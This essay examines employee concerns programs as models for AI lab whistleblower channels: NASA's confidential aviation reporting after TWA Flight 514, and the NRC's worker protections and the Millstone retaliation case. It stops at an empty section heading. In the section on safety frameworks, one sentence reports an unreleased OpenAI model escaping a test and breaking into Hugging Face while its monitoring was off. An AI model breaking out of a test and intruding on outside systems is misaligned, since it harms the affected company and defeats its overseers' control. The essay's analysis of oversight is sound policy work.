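# Employee concerns programs in nuclear power, aviation and aerospace as precedents for AI labs

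## What a speak-up channel has to do

A speak-up channel is any set route, such as a telephone line, by which staff can report a safety problem or disagree with a safety decision. In the United States, industries where a single failure can kill many people have built such channels over about fifty years. Nuclear companies run employee concerns programs (ECPs), which are offices outside the normal chain of command that receive and investigate staff concerns. Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, airlines and pilots, jointly collect reports in which pilots describe their own mistakes. The space agency NASA has a written procedure for engineers who think a decision is wrong. AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have more recently begun to build their own channels.

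The case for all of these programs starts from the observation that the people doing the work often know about a hazard before managers, regulators or the public do.

### Why staff see hazards first

A maintenance worker handles the equipment daily. A manager mostly reads reports about it, an inspector looks at a sample, and the public learns of a fault only if something breaks or someone talks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, wrote in its policy statement *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry to Raise Safety Concerns* (1996) that employees had raised important issues in the past and that public safety had benefited. It also said that the industry was resolving hundreds of concerns a day, though not every one was valid or mattered for safety. The NRC gave no count of accidents averted, so the claim that safety benefited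 rests on its own judgment.

Managers are closer to the work than regulators are, but they are also responsible for its cost and schedule. The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) suggests training managers to notice when operating or maintenance targets are making them less receptive to safety concerns. Regulators rely on staff to tell them when staff have stopped speaking up. *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), a report by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes how plant workers have told NRC inspectors that they are reluctant to take problems to management, and how some have alleged that their employers retaliated against them for raising safety concerns.

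The gap between what insiders and outsiders know is wider at AI labs. A nuclear plant needs a license before it can run, while a lab can train a model and use it for its own research before any outsider has seen it. Regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how the company uses them, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). A regulator must show that its powers cover a system before it can demand information about it, but to show this it needs facts it cannot yet demand, such as the amount of computing used in training.

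In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that, without effective government oversight, staff are among the few people who can hold the labs accountable to the public. More recent reporting shows how much can depend on what staff know. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. They said many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely. The sources are unnamed, and readers cannot test their judgment against the models.

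Outsiders get some access to labs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. But this kind of access depends largely on the lab's consent. Independent monitors inside labs were still only a proposal in California in November 2026, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

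### Five steps from warning to repair

Knowing about a hazard is not enough. A warning has to get through five steps:

1. Someone voices it.
2. It reaches a person with the power to stop the work.
3. Competent people judge it on its technical merits.
4. The organization does something about it.
5. The reporter learns the outcome and suffers no harm for having spoken.

The NRC's concept of a safety-conscious work environment (SCWE, pronounced "skwee") covers much of what a speak-up channel has to do. It means a workplace where staff feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. The agency's current description, *Safety Conscious Work Environment*, adds that the employer reviews concerns promptly, ranks them by their significance for safety, resolves them and reports back to the person who raised them. It doesn't specify who must receive the concern. An office can review a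 warning promptly and still have no power to delay a reactor restart or a launch, so that authority has to be a separate requirement.

Staff stay quiet out of fear or because they think speaking up is futile. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* summarizes research showing that speaking up and holding back are only very weakly correlated. People speak when they expect it to change something, and they hold back when they expect it to hurt them. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports on a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries, in which Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key part in silence. These findings concern workplaces in general, not reactors or AI labs. If they carry over, a company that promises not to retaliate has addressed its staff's fear but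 not their sense that speaking up is futile.

The nearest person to tell about a problem is usually a supervisor, who may have caused it or may lack the authority to stop it. The NRC therefore encourages companies to make employees comfortable approaching a supervisor and to keep other routes open for those who will not. It listed several that companies had used: an open door to higher managers, the quality assurance group, an ombudsman, and an ECP. In its view, "no method of raising potential safety concerns should be discouraged". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes escalating concerns in stages for evaluators who work inside AI labs. They would take a significant concern to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body if it was particularly serious or stayed unresolved, and in exceptional cases to the government. The stages outside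 the lab may be hard to secure while labs take part voluntarily.

Technical judgment means assessing a concern on its merits, regardless of who raised it. That can be difficult because, as the NRC warned in 1996, first-line supervisors may come to see people who bypass the chain of command as "problem employees". Under the NRC's 2005 guidance, how urgently and how deeply a company investigates a concern should depend on its importance to safety. For significant concerns, the company should find the root cause and establish how far the problem extends. An appeal lets someone else catch a wrong answer. Since some warnings are mistaken, reviewers must also be free to reject a concern and explain why.

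A company can judge a concern correctly and still fail to fix the problem. The same guidance ties the speed of the repair to the seriousness of the hazard, and suggests checking later, in some cases, whether the response dealt with the original concern. A growing backlog of old concerns is one sign that a company listens well to its employees but is slow to fix the problems they report.

The NRC thought a program might need to give feedback to employees who raise concerns. It judged that a program's success depended mainly on visible support from management and on how employees perceived the program. Employees who hear nothing will tend to assume that nothing happened. A lack of feedback also discourages later warnings. Hannah (2016), an NRC spokesman, wrote in *A Chilling Effect is Not Cool* that plant staff may hesitate to raise a concern because they fear retaliation or because the company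 did not adequately address earlier concerns.

### Three kinds of channel

Channels differ in what they carry, and a company can have a good one for some warnings and none for others.

- An office that takes concerns serves people who have noticed a hazard and do not want to raise it through their manager. A welder who doubts an inspection record, for example, can take the matter to the plant's ECP.
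- A program for reporting one's own errors collects mistakes that might otherwise stay hidden. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can report it to an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which an aviation company, the FAA and usually a labor union run jointly.
- A procedure for dissent from a pending decision records an engineer's disagreement and carries it up to higher decision-makers. The NRC has such programs for its own staff, who can register a differing view of an agency position or plan and obtain a formal evaluation of it, as Lochbaum (2018) described in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*.

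Employers must handle each kind of report differently. Error reports depend on non-punitive reporting, a promise not to punish people for unintended errors they report, within stated limits. The NRC recognized that in nuclear plants, too, taking action against people who report their own errors can discourage others from mentioning near misses. It suggested that managers treat self-reporting and prompt correction as mitigating circumstances, but it did not recommend immunity.

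The channels also differ in timing. An error report comes after the event and becomes more useful as similar reports accumulate and reveal a pattern. A dissent loses most of its value once the organization has carried out the decision, so an investigation that opens next week does little for an engineer who objects to tomorrow's launch.

### Retaliation, chill and the reporter's name

Retaliation is dismissal, demotion or other harm done to someone because they raised a concern. The NRC's examples of harm include a poor appraisal, a refused promotion, a transfer to a less desirable job and a loss of access, and the concern need only be part of the motive. Motive is usually the hardest part to establish. The agency asks four questions: Did the employee do something the law protects, such as reporting a possible violation? Is the employer taking or proposing a harmful action? Did the employer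 know about the report? Is there evidence that the report led to the action? An employer can still discipline someone who has raised a concern, but only for reasons unrelated to it.

The law tends to protect people who report concerns only when the subject of the report qualifies and they follow the established procedure, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* objected that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks it warned about were not yet regulated.

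Retaliation against one person can discourage many others from speaking up. In *The Importance of Paying Attention to "Chill"* (2012), the NRC distinguished a chilling effect, where one person perceives that the employer suppresses or discourages safety concerns, from a chilled work environment, where a group does. Outright discrimination can create that perception, but so can slow or missing responses to concerns. A chill can also exist without a proven violation. At the University of Missouri's research reactor in 2000, NRC investigators identified no specific violation of the agency's requirements but confirmed that staff were reluctant to bring safety concerns to management for fear of retaliation. Even a justified dismissal can have this effect if colleagues see it as retaliation. In such cases, the NRC suggests that managers delay the action while they review it, or explain it to the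 workforce as far as privacy allows.

Reporters can lower their risk by keeping their names from some or all of the people involved. The receiver of a confidential report knows who wrote it but shields the reporter from others, while an anonymous report hides the name from the receiver too. Anonymity protects better against leaks and against an office that sides with management, but it is then harder to send the reporter an answer or to ask questions that may be needed to understand the concern. The NRC therefore favors feedback arrangements that anonymous reporters can use, and it treats the share of anonymous concerns as a possible indicator of how freely staff feel they can speak. In a small team, anonymity may not help much, because the technical details can identify the reporter. Six of the thirteen signers of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* withheld their names,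 including four who were still at OpenAI. The letter asked the labs for a "verifiably anonymous" route to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization.

### What a safety framework promises

Many of the concerns that AI lab staff might raise involve the lab's safety framework, its published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it must do before releasing a model or training it further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve frameworks. All twelve promise safeguards on released models, nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities (such as helping someone make a biological weapon), nine give conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray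 and colleagues, 2025) found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. Precise wording would solve only part of this problem, because companies run the tests, apply the safeguards and decide whether to continue internally, often with models that nobody else has used. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said in September 2026 that the evaluations labs publish before a release may not represent how they have actually used the model (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). That summer, an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. The public learned from OpenAI's own account that monitoring had not been running on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Staff who set up and run such tests could notice missing monitoring while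 the test is still under way.

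## 1974 to 1976: pilots report their errors to NASA instead of the FAA

On December 1, 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514, a Boeing 727, flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles International Airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place about six weeks earlier but landed safely. That crew had told their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines. The FAA set up a national program for reporting such errors in 1975. Pilots did not trust the FAA to receive the reports, and in April 1976 NASA took over the job.

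### The same mistake, six weeks apart

Flight 514 was bound for Washington National Airport, but high crosswinds had stopped landings there and the crew diverted to Dulles. They were at 7,000 feet and 44 nautical miles from Dulles when the controller cleared them for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this to mean they could descend immediately to 1,800 feet. The overhead view on his chart showed a minimum of 3,400 feet until a point about 18 nautical miles out. The side view covered only the last few miles, where 1,800 feet was safe. He noticed the 3,400-foot minimum on the way down and decided it did not apply. The aircraft hit a mountain about 25 nautical miles from Dulles, at an elevation of about 1,670 feet.

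The captain had expected the controller to mention any altitude limit, while the controller had expected the crew to follow the chart. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, concluded in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) that the probable cause was the crew's decision to descend, which it traced to unclear air traffic control procedures.

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had received a similar clearance for the same runway. They too descended to 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles out, and realized their error only after landing. That January, United had started an internal safety program that let its pilots report incidents anonymously. The company promised not to punish anyone over a report or identify anyone to outside agencies. United looked into the incident, spoke to FAA staff in the Dulles tower and reminded its crews that "cleared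 for approach" generally left them on their own. But several of its pilots had read the chart correctly when asked to review it, and the company saw no need to recommend that the FAA change anything. The FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, a later account of the crash, concludes that the accident might not have happened if the warning had circulated more widely.

Better reporting would have solved only part of the problem, because the Air Force and TWA had already told the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase. In December 1970 the FAA cautioned its controllers about the misunderstanding, but it cancelled the notice less than six months later. The NTSB listed as a contributing factor the agency's failure to act on a problem it had known about for several years.

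At the time, the FAA had no formal system through which pilots or controllers could report unsafe flight procedures around airports. Witnesses told the NTSB that people kept such reports from the FAA and the airlines because they were afraid of punishment. The witnesses recommended a system that gave immunity to people who reported problems.

### A receiver with no power to punish

The FAA launched its Aviation Safety Reporting Program in the spring of 1975. It offered to waive disciplinary action against people who promptly reported an incident, and against others involved in it, except in cases of crimes, accidents, reckless operation, willful misconduct or gross negligence. But pilots reporting their own violations still had to write to the agency that could suspend their certificates. William Reynard, who later directed the NASA system, wrote in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*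 that misgivings about the FAA's role soon became obvious. He thought earlier reporting programs had also disappointed because people hesitate to describe their mistakes to an authority that can discipline them.

According to Linda Connell, another former director, the pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the information and pressed for NASA instead. *Safety through confidentiality*, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) article that includes her account, also says that the FAA's program had received no reports after six months. That cannot have persuaded the agency to change course, because the FAA and NASA signed their agreement on August 15, 1975, little more than three months after the program began.

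NASA is a research organization and has no authority over pilots. Its Ames Research Center in California already studied human error in aviation and wanted the data. Under the agreement, the FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and NASA runs it and removes names before passing anything on. In the FAA's own program, pilots had to trust officials not to act on what they read. Under ASRS, FAA officials do not learn who wrote a report, so the pilot's protection depends much less on their goodwill. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* also credits an advisory committee from across aviation, whose members helped design the system and then promoted it to their unions.

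The ASRS opened on April 15, 1976. In its first quarter it received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards, according to its first quarterly report, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The FAA and others replied to 108 of these alerts, and action was under way in 70 cases. The contrast with the FAA's program suggests that it mattered who received the reports, but we can't tell how much, because the new system also had the union's support and a strong offer of immunity. Britain set up a similar system in 1982 and Canada in 1985, and NASA used the model for its own staff after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

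### From report to alert

Anyone can report a hazard they saw or a mistake they made. Most reports come from pilots, flight attendants, controllers, mechanics and dispatchers. An identification strip at the top of the form holds the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, at least two analysts screen each report within five working days, and many of the program's analysts are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics. They look for urgent hazards and choose which reports need fuller analysis. If something is unclear, an analyst may telephone the reporter.

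NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter, keeping no copy. Analysts delete names, companies and anything else that could identify the people involved. In the public database, "ZZZ" replaces an airport's name. The analysts code each selected report by the type of event and the factors behind it, and a second reviewer checks the work. Finally, NASA destroys the original report.

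A report is therefore confidential at first and becomes anonymous once NASA returns the strip to the reporter. After that, NASA has no name to leak or hand over, but it can no longer contact the reporter if the report becomes more important years later.

When a report describes a hazard that someone could fix, NASA sends a version without names to the organization responsible. Urgent matters go out as alert bulletins and others as "for your information" notices. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles International Airport received a notice about confusing taxiway markings. It replied that the area met standards but that it would enlarge the painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. AOPA describes a case in which mirrors at an FAA-approved solar power plant in the California desert were dazzling pilots. The ASRS issued an alert, the state's energy commission also learned of the problem,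 and complaints fell after the mirrors were repositioned.

Reynard said each strip went back to the reporter with a letter of thanks, two blank forms and the latest issue of *Callback*, a monthly newsletter that prints extracts from reports.

### The terms of protection

People who file ASRS reports have two protections. The first is a 1979 federal regulation, section 91.25, which bars the FAA from using the reports, "or information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action, except for information about crimes and accidents.

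The regulation does not stop the FAA from acting on evidence it gets elsewhere, such as a complaint from a controller. For those cases there is a waiver of penalties. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the current terms, treats filing a report as a sign of a constructive attitude. The FAA may still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a certificate if all of these conditions hold:

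- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation during the five years before the event.
- The person proves that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip is the proof of filing. Gilbert (2007) explained in *NASA Clarifies Its Aviation Safety Reporting System* that it covers only the person named on it, after some pilots had tried to file for their first officers too. The waiver binds the FAA but not employers. It also excludes air traffic controllers who are covered by their own reporting program.

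Someone who reports an accident or a crime to the ASRS loses confidentiality as well as immunity. NASA forwards the report, with the name still on it, to the FAA and to either the NTSB (for accidents) or the Justice Department (for crimes). NASA tells people not to send either kind of report.

The FAA narrowed the waiver in July 1979 after a dispute over whether reporters should have immunity from penalties at all. Reynard believed the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the program, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules. He thought a reporting system could perhaps succeed without a waiver of penalties, but not without a bar on using the reports against the people who wrote them. According to AOPA, about 42 percent of reports did not involve a broken rule. Those reporters had no penalty to escape, which fits Reynard's view.

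### Fifty years of reports

By April 2026 the ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Intake now generally exceeds 10,000 reports a month and averaged 11,000 in 2025, according to AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025). It was lower in February 2026, at 8,846 reports. Pilots wrote about 70 percent of that month's reports and mechanics wrote 3 percent.

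Most reports now reach NASA through airlines rather than directly from the people who wrote them. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, filed to renew approval for the forms, NASA expected about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, 107,100 of them forwarded by airlines. Many airlines collect reports through an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) and send copies to NASA. This keeps warnings from staying inside one airline, as United's had. But the rise in volume is weak evidence of growing trust in NASA, since most of these reporters wrote to their employer's program first.

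The FAA states that confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management, and AOPA reported in 2018 that the ASRS had never exposed a reporter's identity. Neither cites an outside audit. The FAA sponsors the program, and AOPA's article relied on the program's former director. Still, a pilot whose report had led to a penalty would have had good reason to complain publicly.

Connell told AOPA that ASRS funding had been flat since 1997, and processing the reports costs about $3 million a year. In its first quarter, the ASRS issued one alert for every 11 reports. In February 2026 it issued 36 alerts, or one for about every 246 reports. Much of the difference could be because several reports describe the same event or more reports describe minor errors, but it could also be because analysts have less time for each report.

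### What the ASRS cannot do

The ASRS does not investigate individual cases. Its analysts may call the reporter, but they are not allowed to check the story with anyone else and lack the resources to investigate. Reynard accepted that reports reflect their writers' biases and fears. He valued the reports because they could explain why someone had made a mistake, which investigators often struggle to establish after a fatal crash.

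NASA cannot make anyone fix a hazard. It has no authority to ground an aircraft, redraw a chart or close a taxiway, and it does not issue formal safety recommendations. This lack of power makes pilots willing to write to NASA, but it also leaves every repair to the FAA, an airport, an airline or a manufacturer. An alert from NASA in 1974 would have told other airlines about United's near miss, but it could not have forced the FAA to change the wording of its clearances. The FAA changed its procedures after the crash so that controllers state altitude limits during such approaches.

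The number of reports doesn't measure the rate of accidents, or even of errors, because people choose whether to report. NASA warns that the reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air. Reports to the ASRS fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic reduced air traffic, and rose again to 106,087 by 2023. A fall can also mean that people have stopped reporting. According to AIN, when reports to a separate program run by ACSF, a safety group for charter operators, declined in 2025, the group cautioned that employees might be taking part less. NASA says the number of accidents the ASRS has prevented is unknowable.

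## 1978 to 1999: legal protection for nuclear workers and the loss of trust at Millstone

In 1978 Congress made it illegal to retaliate against nuclear workers for raising safety concerns. A worker could complain to the Department of Labor, and the NRC later adopted its own rule, which let it fine employers. The nuclear law helped workers only after an employer had harmed them, whereas NASA protected pilots by removing their names before anyone could use a report against them. The Millstone plant in Connecticut was subject to the law and the rule and had a concerns program, yet in 1996 the NRC concluded that some employees there were reluctant to report safety problems. The NRC ordered the company to fix this, under outside supervision, before restarting any of the plant's three reactors.

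### A remedy for the worker and a penalty for the company

The 1978 law, a new section of the Energy Reorganization Act, clearly covered workers who went to the government, but federal appeals courts disagreed about whether it covered those who had told only a supervisor. In 1984 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held in *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems* that the law protected internal complaints. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the opposite that year in *Brown & Root v. Donovan*. Under the Fifth Circuit's reading, a worker who told the employer first had less protection than one who went straight to the regulator. Congress settled the question in 1992 by amending the law to cover concerns that workers raise with their employers. It also extended the deadline for filing a complaint from 30 days to 180.

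The Labor Department can order a remedy for the individual, such as reinstatement or back pay. The NRC's rule, 10 CFR 50.7, bars plant owners and their contractors from discriminating against employees who raise safety concerns, and the NRC can penalize the company and the managers responsible. But the NRC can't order reinstatement, so a worker who wants their job back also has to go to the Labor Department. One agency can use the other's findings in its own case. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (1996), which proposed a $100,000 fine at Millstone, was based on a Labor Department judge's decision that the company and a contractor had discriminated against a worker.

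The two agencies also start from different evidence. The NRC's *Report of Review, Millstone Units 1, 2, and 3* (1999) explains that a worker can open a Labor Department case by showing that the harm came soon after the worker raised a concern, usually within a year. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason for its action, but the worker still has to prove that retaliation was more likely than not. The reviewers thought the NRC should not rely on timing in this way, because its investigators can question employees and obtain company documents. They recommended that the NRC bring a case only if it could reasonably expect to prove retaliation by the same standard. The concern must have played a meaningful part in the employer's decision, and a manager's knowledge of it alone is not enough.

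### Thousands of concerns at the Tennessee Valley Authority

In 1985, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, was within a few months of starting its first reactor at Watts Bar, Tennessee, when employees began to voice safety concerns, according to Electricity Forum's *TVA will outline changes made to limit chilling environment*. TVA hired an outside contractor, Quality Technology Company, to interview the plant's workers and record their concerns. According to a memo by Whitt (1985), *Transmittal of Investigation Reports*, TVA's nuclear safety staff accepted the investigation reports and sent them to the contractor, which wrote the replies to employees. Workers could therefore get an answer without dealing with TVA managers.

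The interviews produced more concerns than TVA's existing staff could handle. One supervisor described the growing workload in testimony on file at the NRC. TVA created a separate investigations group in May 1985 and made it a branch in August, with him in charge. In December, at the contractor's request, TVA relieved him of supervisory duties while it looked into concerns in which he was accused of harassment.

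The total came to more than 5,800 concerns. TVA's manager of nuclear power set up a special program to evaluate them and publish the results by subject. Many had little to do with reactor safety. One 44-page report, for example, is titled *Equal Employment Opportunity*. Another TVA report examined why so many concerns had built up. It found that before 1986 lines of responsibility in the nuclear program were seldom clear and often shifted, and some managers may have discouraged staff from submitting concerns.

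Watts Bar's first reactor did not receive a license to load fuel until November 1995. By then it had taken 23 years and $7 billion to build, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Power Plant in Tennessee Is Fueling a Debate Over Safety* (1995). The interviews account for only part of that time and cost, since the project was already years old when they began. But the reactor was nearly finished by then, so repairs were expensive because they meant reopening completed work. In *Watts Bar Unbarred* (1995), TVA's nuclear chief, Kingsley, wrote that the company now had one of the best concerns programs in the industry and that independent surveys showed employees felt free to speak. In March 2016, however, the NRC told TVA that some operations staff at the plant might not feel comfortable raising safety concerns, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety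 Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*.

### The spent-fuel complaint at Millstone

Northeast Utilities, which owned Millstone, already had a record of retaliation. In May 1993 the NRC (1993) proposed a $100,000 fine for the harassment of Paul Blanch, a supervisor who had raised a safety issue that could also have affected other plants. The investigation had begun in December 1989. Lawyers for Northeast Utilities argued that nobody had intentionally discriminated against Blanch and that he could not reasonably have thought otherwise. Blanch told the NRC that employees considered the agency's enforcement totally ineffective, and that the company had 50 harassment complaints, the third most in the country. The NRC fined the company another $100,000 in July 1994 over its treatment of a different engineer.

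By then a third engineer, George Galatis, was pursuing a problem with used fuel. Fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, so plants wait before moving it to a pool of water. The longer they wait, the less heat the pool's cooling system has to remove. According to the safety report for Millstone's Unit 1, the plant would normally move part of the fuel after 150 hours and, in an abnormal case, all of it after 250 hours.

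In March 1992 Galatis was ordering a part for the pool's cooling system and needed to know how much heat the system had to remove. He told TIME for its March 1996 article *Nuclear Warriors* that the safety report had no calculation for what the plant was actually doing. By his account, Unit 1 was putting 23 million BTUs, a measure of heat, into a pool that the company had analyzed for only 8 million. Colleagues in the licensing department said they had the analysis but could not produce it. He described the problem in a memo that June. The company did not act on it for three months, until he filed an internal violation notice and a spent-fuel specialist backed him in writing.

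Eric DeBarba, a vice president, told TIME that the calculations were too cautious, that the pool had never boiled and that the company had "legitimate professional differences of opinion". In October 1993 the company reported to the NRC that the pool could have exceeded its temperature limit, but left out the dates of at least seven outages in which it had started moving the full core too early.

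Galatis went to the NRC in April 1994, waited months and then submitted a letter listing 16 problems. He told TIME that his performance rating fell, that the company sent his personnel file to its lawyers and that DeBarba offered to move him out of the nuclear group. DeBarba said he was unaware of any harassment. According to TIME, bonuses at Northeast favored employees who did not raise costly safety issues, although the company said it had other bonuses for those who did.

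In August 1995 Galatis and a citizens' group, We the People, petitioned the NRC to deny the company permission to move the full core routinely. Before a public meeting that autumn, a senior vice president warned employees in a memo that "experienced antinuclear activists" wanted to shut the station and eliminate 2,500 jobs. TIME reported that one colleague told Galatis, "You're taking food out of my girl's mouth." The memo gave his coworkers a reason to see him as a threat to their pay, even though it did not discipline anyone.

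The NRC granted the permission on November 9, the day after a public meeting near the plant. Taylor (1996) explained in *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* that agency staff had independently checked the company's analysis and equipment and found the proposal acceptable. They had not discussed the company's past conduct at the meeting because investigations were under way. In December the NRC's inspector general reported that inspectors at the plant and officials at headquarters had known about the full-core moves but had not realized that the moves might break the rules.

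The NRC gave its final answer in May 1999, almost seven years after Galatis wrote his memo, and upheld only part of his complaint. Routinely moving the full core broke no rule, according to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999), and the agency encouraged the practice to reduce risk during shutdowns. But in most refueling outages between 1974 and 1991, Millstone's operator had started moving Unit 1's fuel earlier than the unit's safety report assumed, without analyzing whether the pool could handle the heat. The operator had also connected a second cooling system without written procedures and had twice given the NRC incomplete information.

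The pool never exceeded its temperature limit, so DeBarba was right that it had handled the heat. In most of those outages, however, the heat was more than the pool's own cooling system was designed to remove, and the second system removed the rest. Galatis was also right that the company had been operating without the analysis needed to show that the pool would stay within its limit.

### The 1994 review and the policy of 1996

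While Galatis was trying to get an answer, the NRC was reviewing how it protected workers like him from retaliation. It set up a review team in 1993 after critics questioned its efforts. The team held four public meetings, including one in New London, near Millstone, which the NRC (1993) transcribed. The team's January 1994 report made numerous recommendations, including several for a policy statement encouraging companies to create a workplace where staff could speak freely.

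In a draft statement published in February 1995, the NRC (1995) argued that remedies for workers and penalties for companies could take a long time, so everyone would be better off if employers prevented retaliation or resolved it quickly themselves. It published the final statement in May 1996.

The NRC asked companies to maintain a safety-conscious work environment and set out how they should respond when someone alleges retaliation. Senior managers should make sure the right people review the case. The company may keep paying the employee during the dispute, which the NRC calls a holding period, so that colleagues are not discouraged from speaking up. Plant owners remain responsible for how their contractors treat staff. Employees may go to the NRC at any time, but the agency normally expects them to tell their employer first or at the same time, because the employer knows the plant and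 can fix problems faster.

The statement created no new requirements. The NRC can punish retaliation under its existing rule, but it cannot cite a company merely for lacking a concerns program. Between the draft and the final text, the wording became softer in several places:

| Subject | Draft, February 1995 | Final statement, May 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Routes outside the chain of command | It is important that companies provide them | Companies decide whether they need them |
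| Feedback to employees | A necessary part of a concerns program | May be a necessary part |
| Contractors | The NRC expects owners to act | Owners should consider acting |
| Alleged retaliation | Senior managers should become involved | Senior managers should see that the appropriate level of management is involved |

The public comments help explain the changes. Some commenters questioned whether concerns programs fostered a strong safety culture. Others thought the draft too prescriptive, or objected that its expectations for contractors were in effect new requirements. To impose requirements, the NRC would have had to follow the federal rulemaking procedure and its own backfit rule, which limits new requirements for existing plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, discussed the draft with the NRC at two public meetings and proposed its own version.

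The main worry on the workers' side was that telling employees to go to their employer would discourage them from going to the NRC. The agency responded by deleting a sentence about employees' duty to inform their employers and warning companies that it would look closely at any punishment of an employee for going to the NRC first. Another objection was that the NRC did not need the statement if it used its existing powers to fine or prosecute those who retaliated. The NRC did not identify who made each comment, but Blanch had similarly argued that the harassment would stop only if penalties were severe enough to deter it.

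The NRC argued for flexibility on the grounds that improvements work best when they come from inside a company, and that a program suited to one plant may not suit another. A very small company might not need a separate office. But this approach leaves the agency little to enforce until someone has suffered retaliation, and by then colleagues may already have stopped raising concerns.

Millstone had an employee concerns program, so a rule requiring every plant to have one would not have solved that problem there. The industry adopted such programs widely without a mandate. In 2021 an executive at Dominion Energy, Millstone's later owner, said that every nuclear plant had one (The Day, *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2021).

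### What the NRC ordered in October 1996

In December 1995 the NRC began a review of how the company and its own staff had handled ten years of employee concerns at Millstone. The review, published the following October (NRC, 1996), found that most of the concerns mattered little for safety, but many involved potentially important problems with procedures or quality checks, and a few proved significant. The company's managers had known about every weakness the review identified. Internal studies had described the lack of trust between staff and managers as early as August 1991, and later ones repeated the finding. The reviewers also criticized the NRC, where some staff had treated allegations as a burden that distracted them from more important work.

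Millstone's existing concerns office had only three or four full-time staff. In January 1996 the company's own assessors judged it ineffective and blamed a lack of support from executives. They also found that managers tended to punish people who raised concerns. Staff kept taking their problems to the NRC, which had been receiving an average of 42 allegations a year.

By the time the review came out, all three reactors were idle. Unit 1 had stopped for refueling in November 1995. The company shut down Units 2 and 3 early in 1996 after finding safety equipment it could not rely on. That June the NRC placed Millstone in the most serious category of its watch list, which meant no unit could restart without a vote by the agency's commissioners.

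The NRC used that leverage in its *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996). Before restarting any unit, the company had to produce and carry out a plan for resolving employees' concerns and preventing retaliation. It also had to hire an outside organization, approved by the NRC, to oversee the work. The May policy had described a safety-conscious workplace as an expectation, and the order made it a condition of running a reactor at Millstone.

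The order gave the outside overseers free access to the site. They would audit how the company handled concerns, investigate harassment complaints when necessary and survey the staff. At least every quarter, they had to send their findings to the NRC and the company at the same time, so managers could not edit a report before the regulator saw it. If a worker brought them a safety concern, the overseers were to suggest taking it to the company, then to the NRC. If the worker refused both, the overseers had to pass it to the NRC. They could withhold the worker's name from anyone except the NRC.

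The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants, and the NRC approved the firm in 1997 after interviewing each member of the team. None had worked on Millstone before. The company and the consultants had to certify that they were financially independent of each other, apart from this contract. The contract also barred Little Harbor from further work for Northeast for a year after the order ended, to remove any incentive to write flattering reports to win more business.

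### Rebuilding the concerns program

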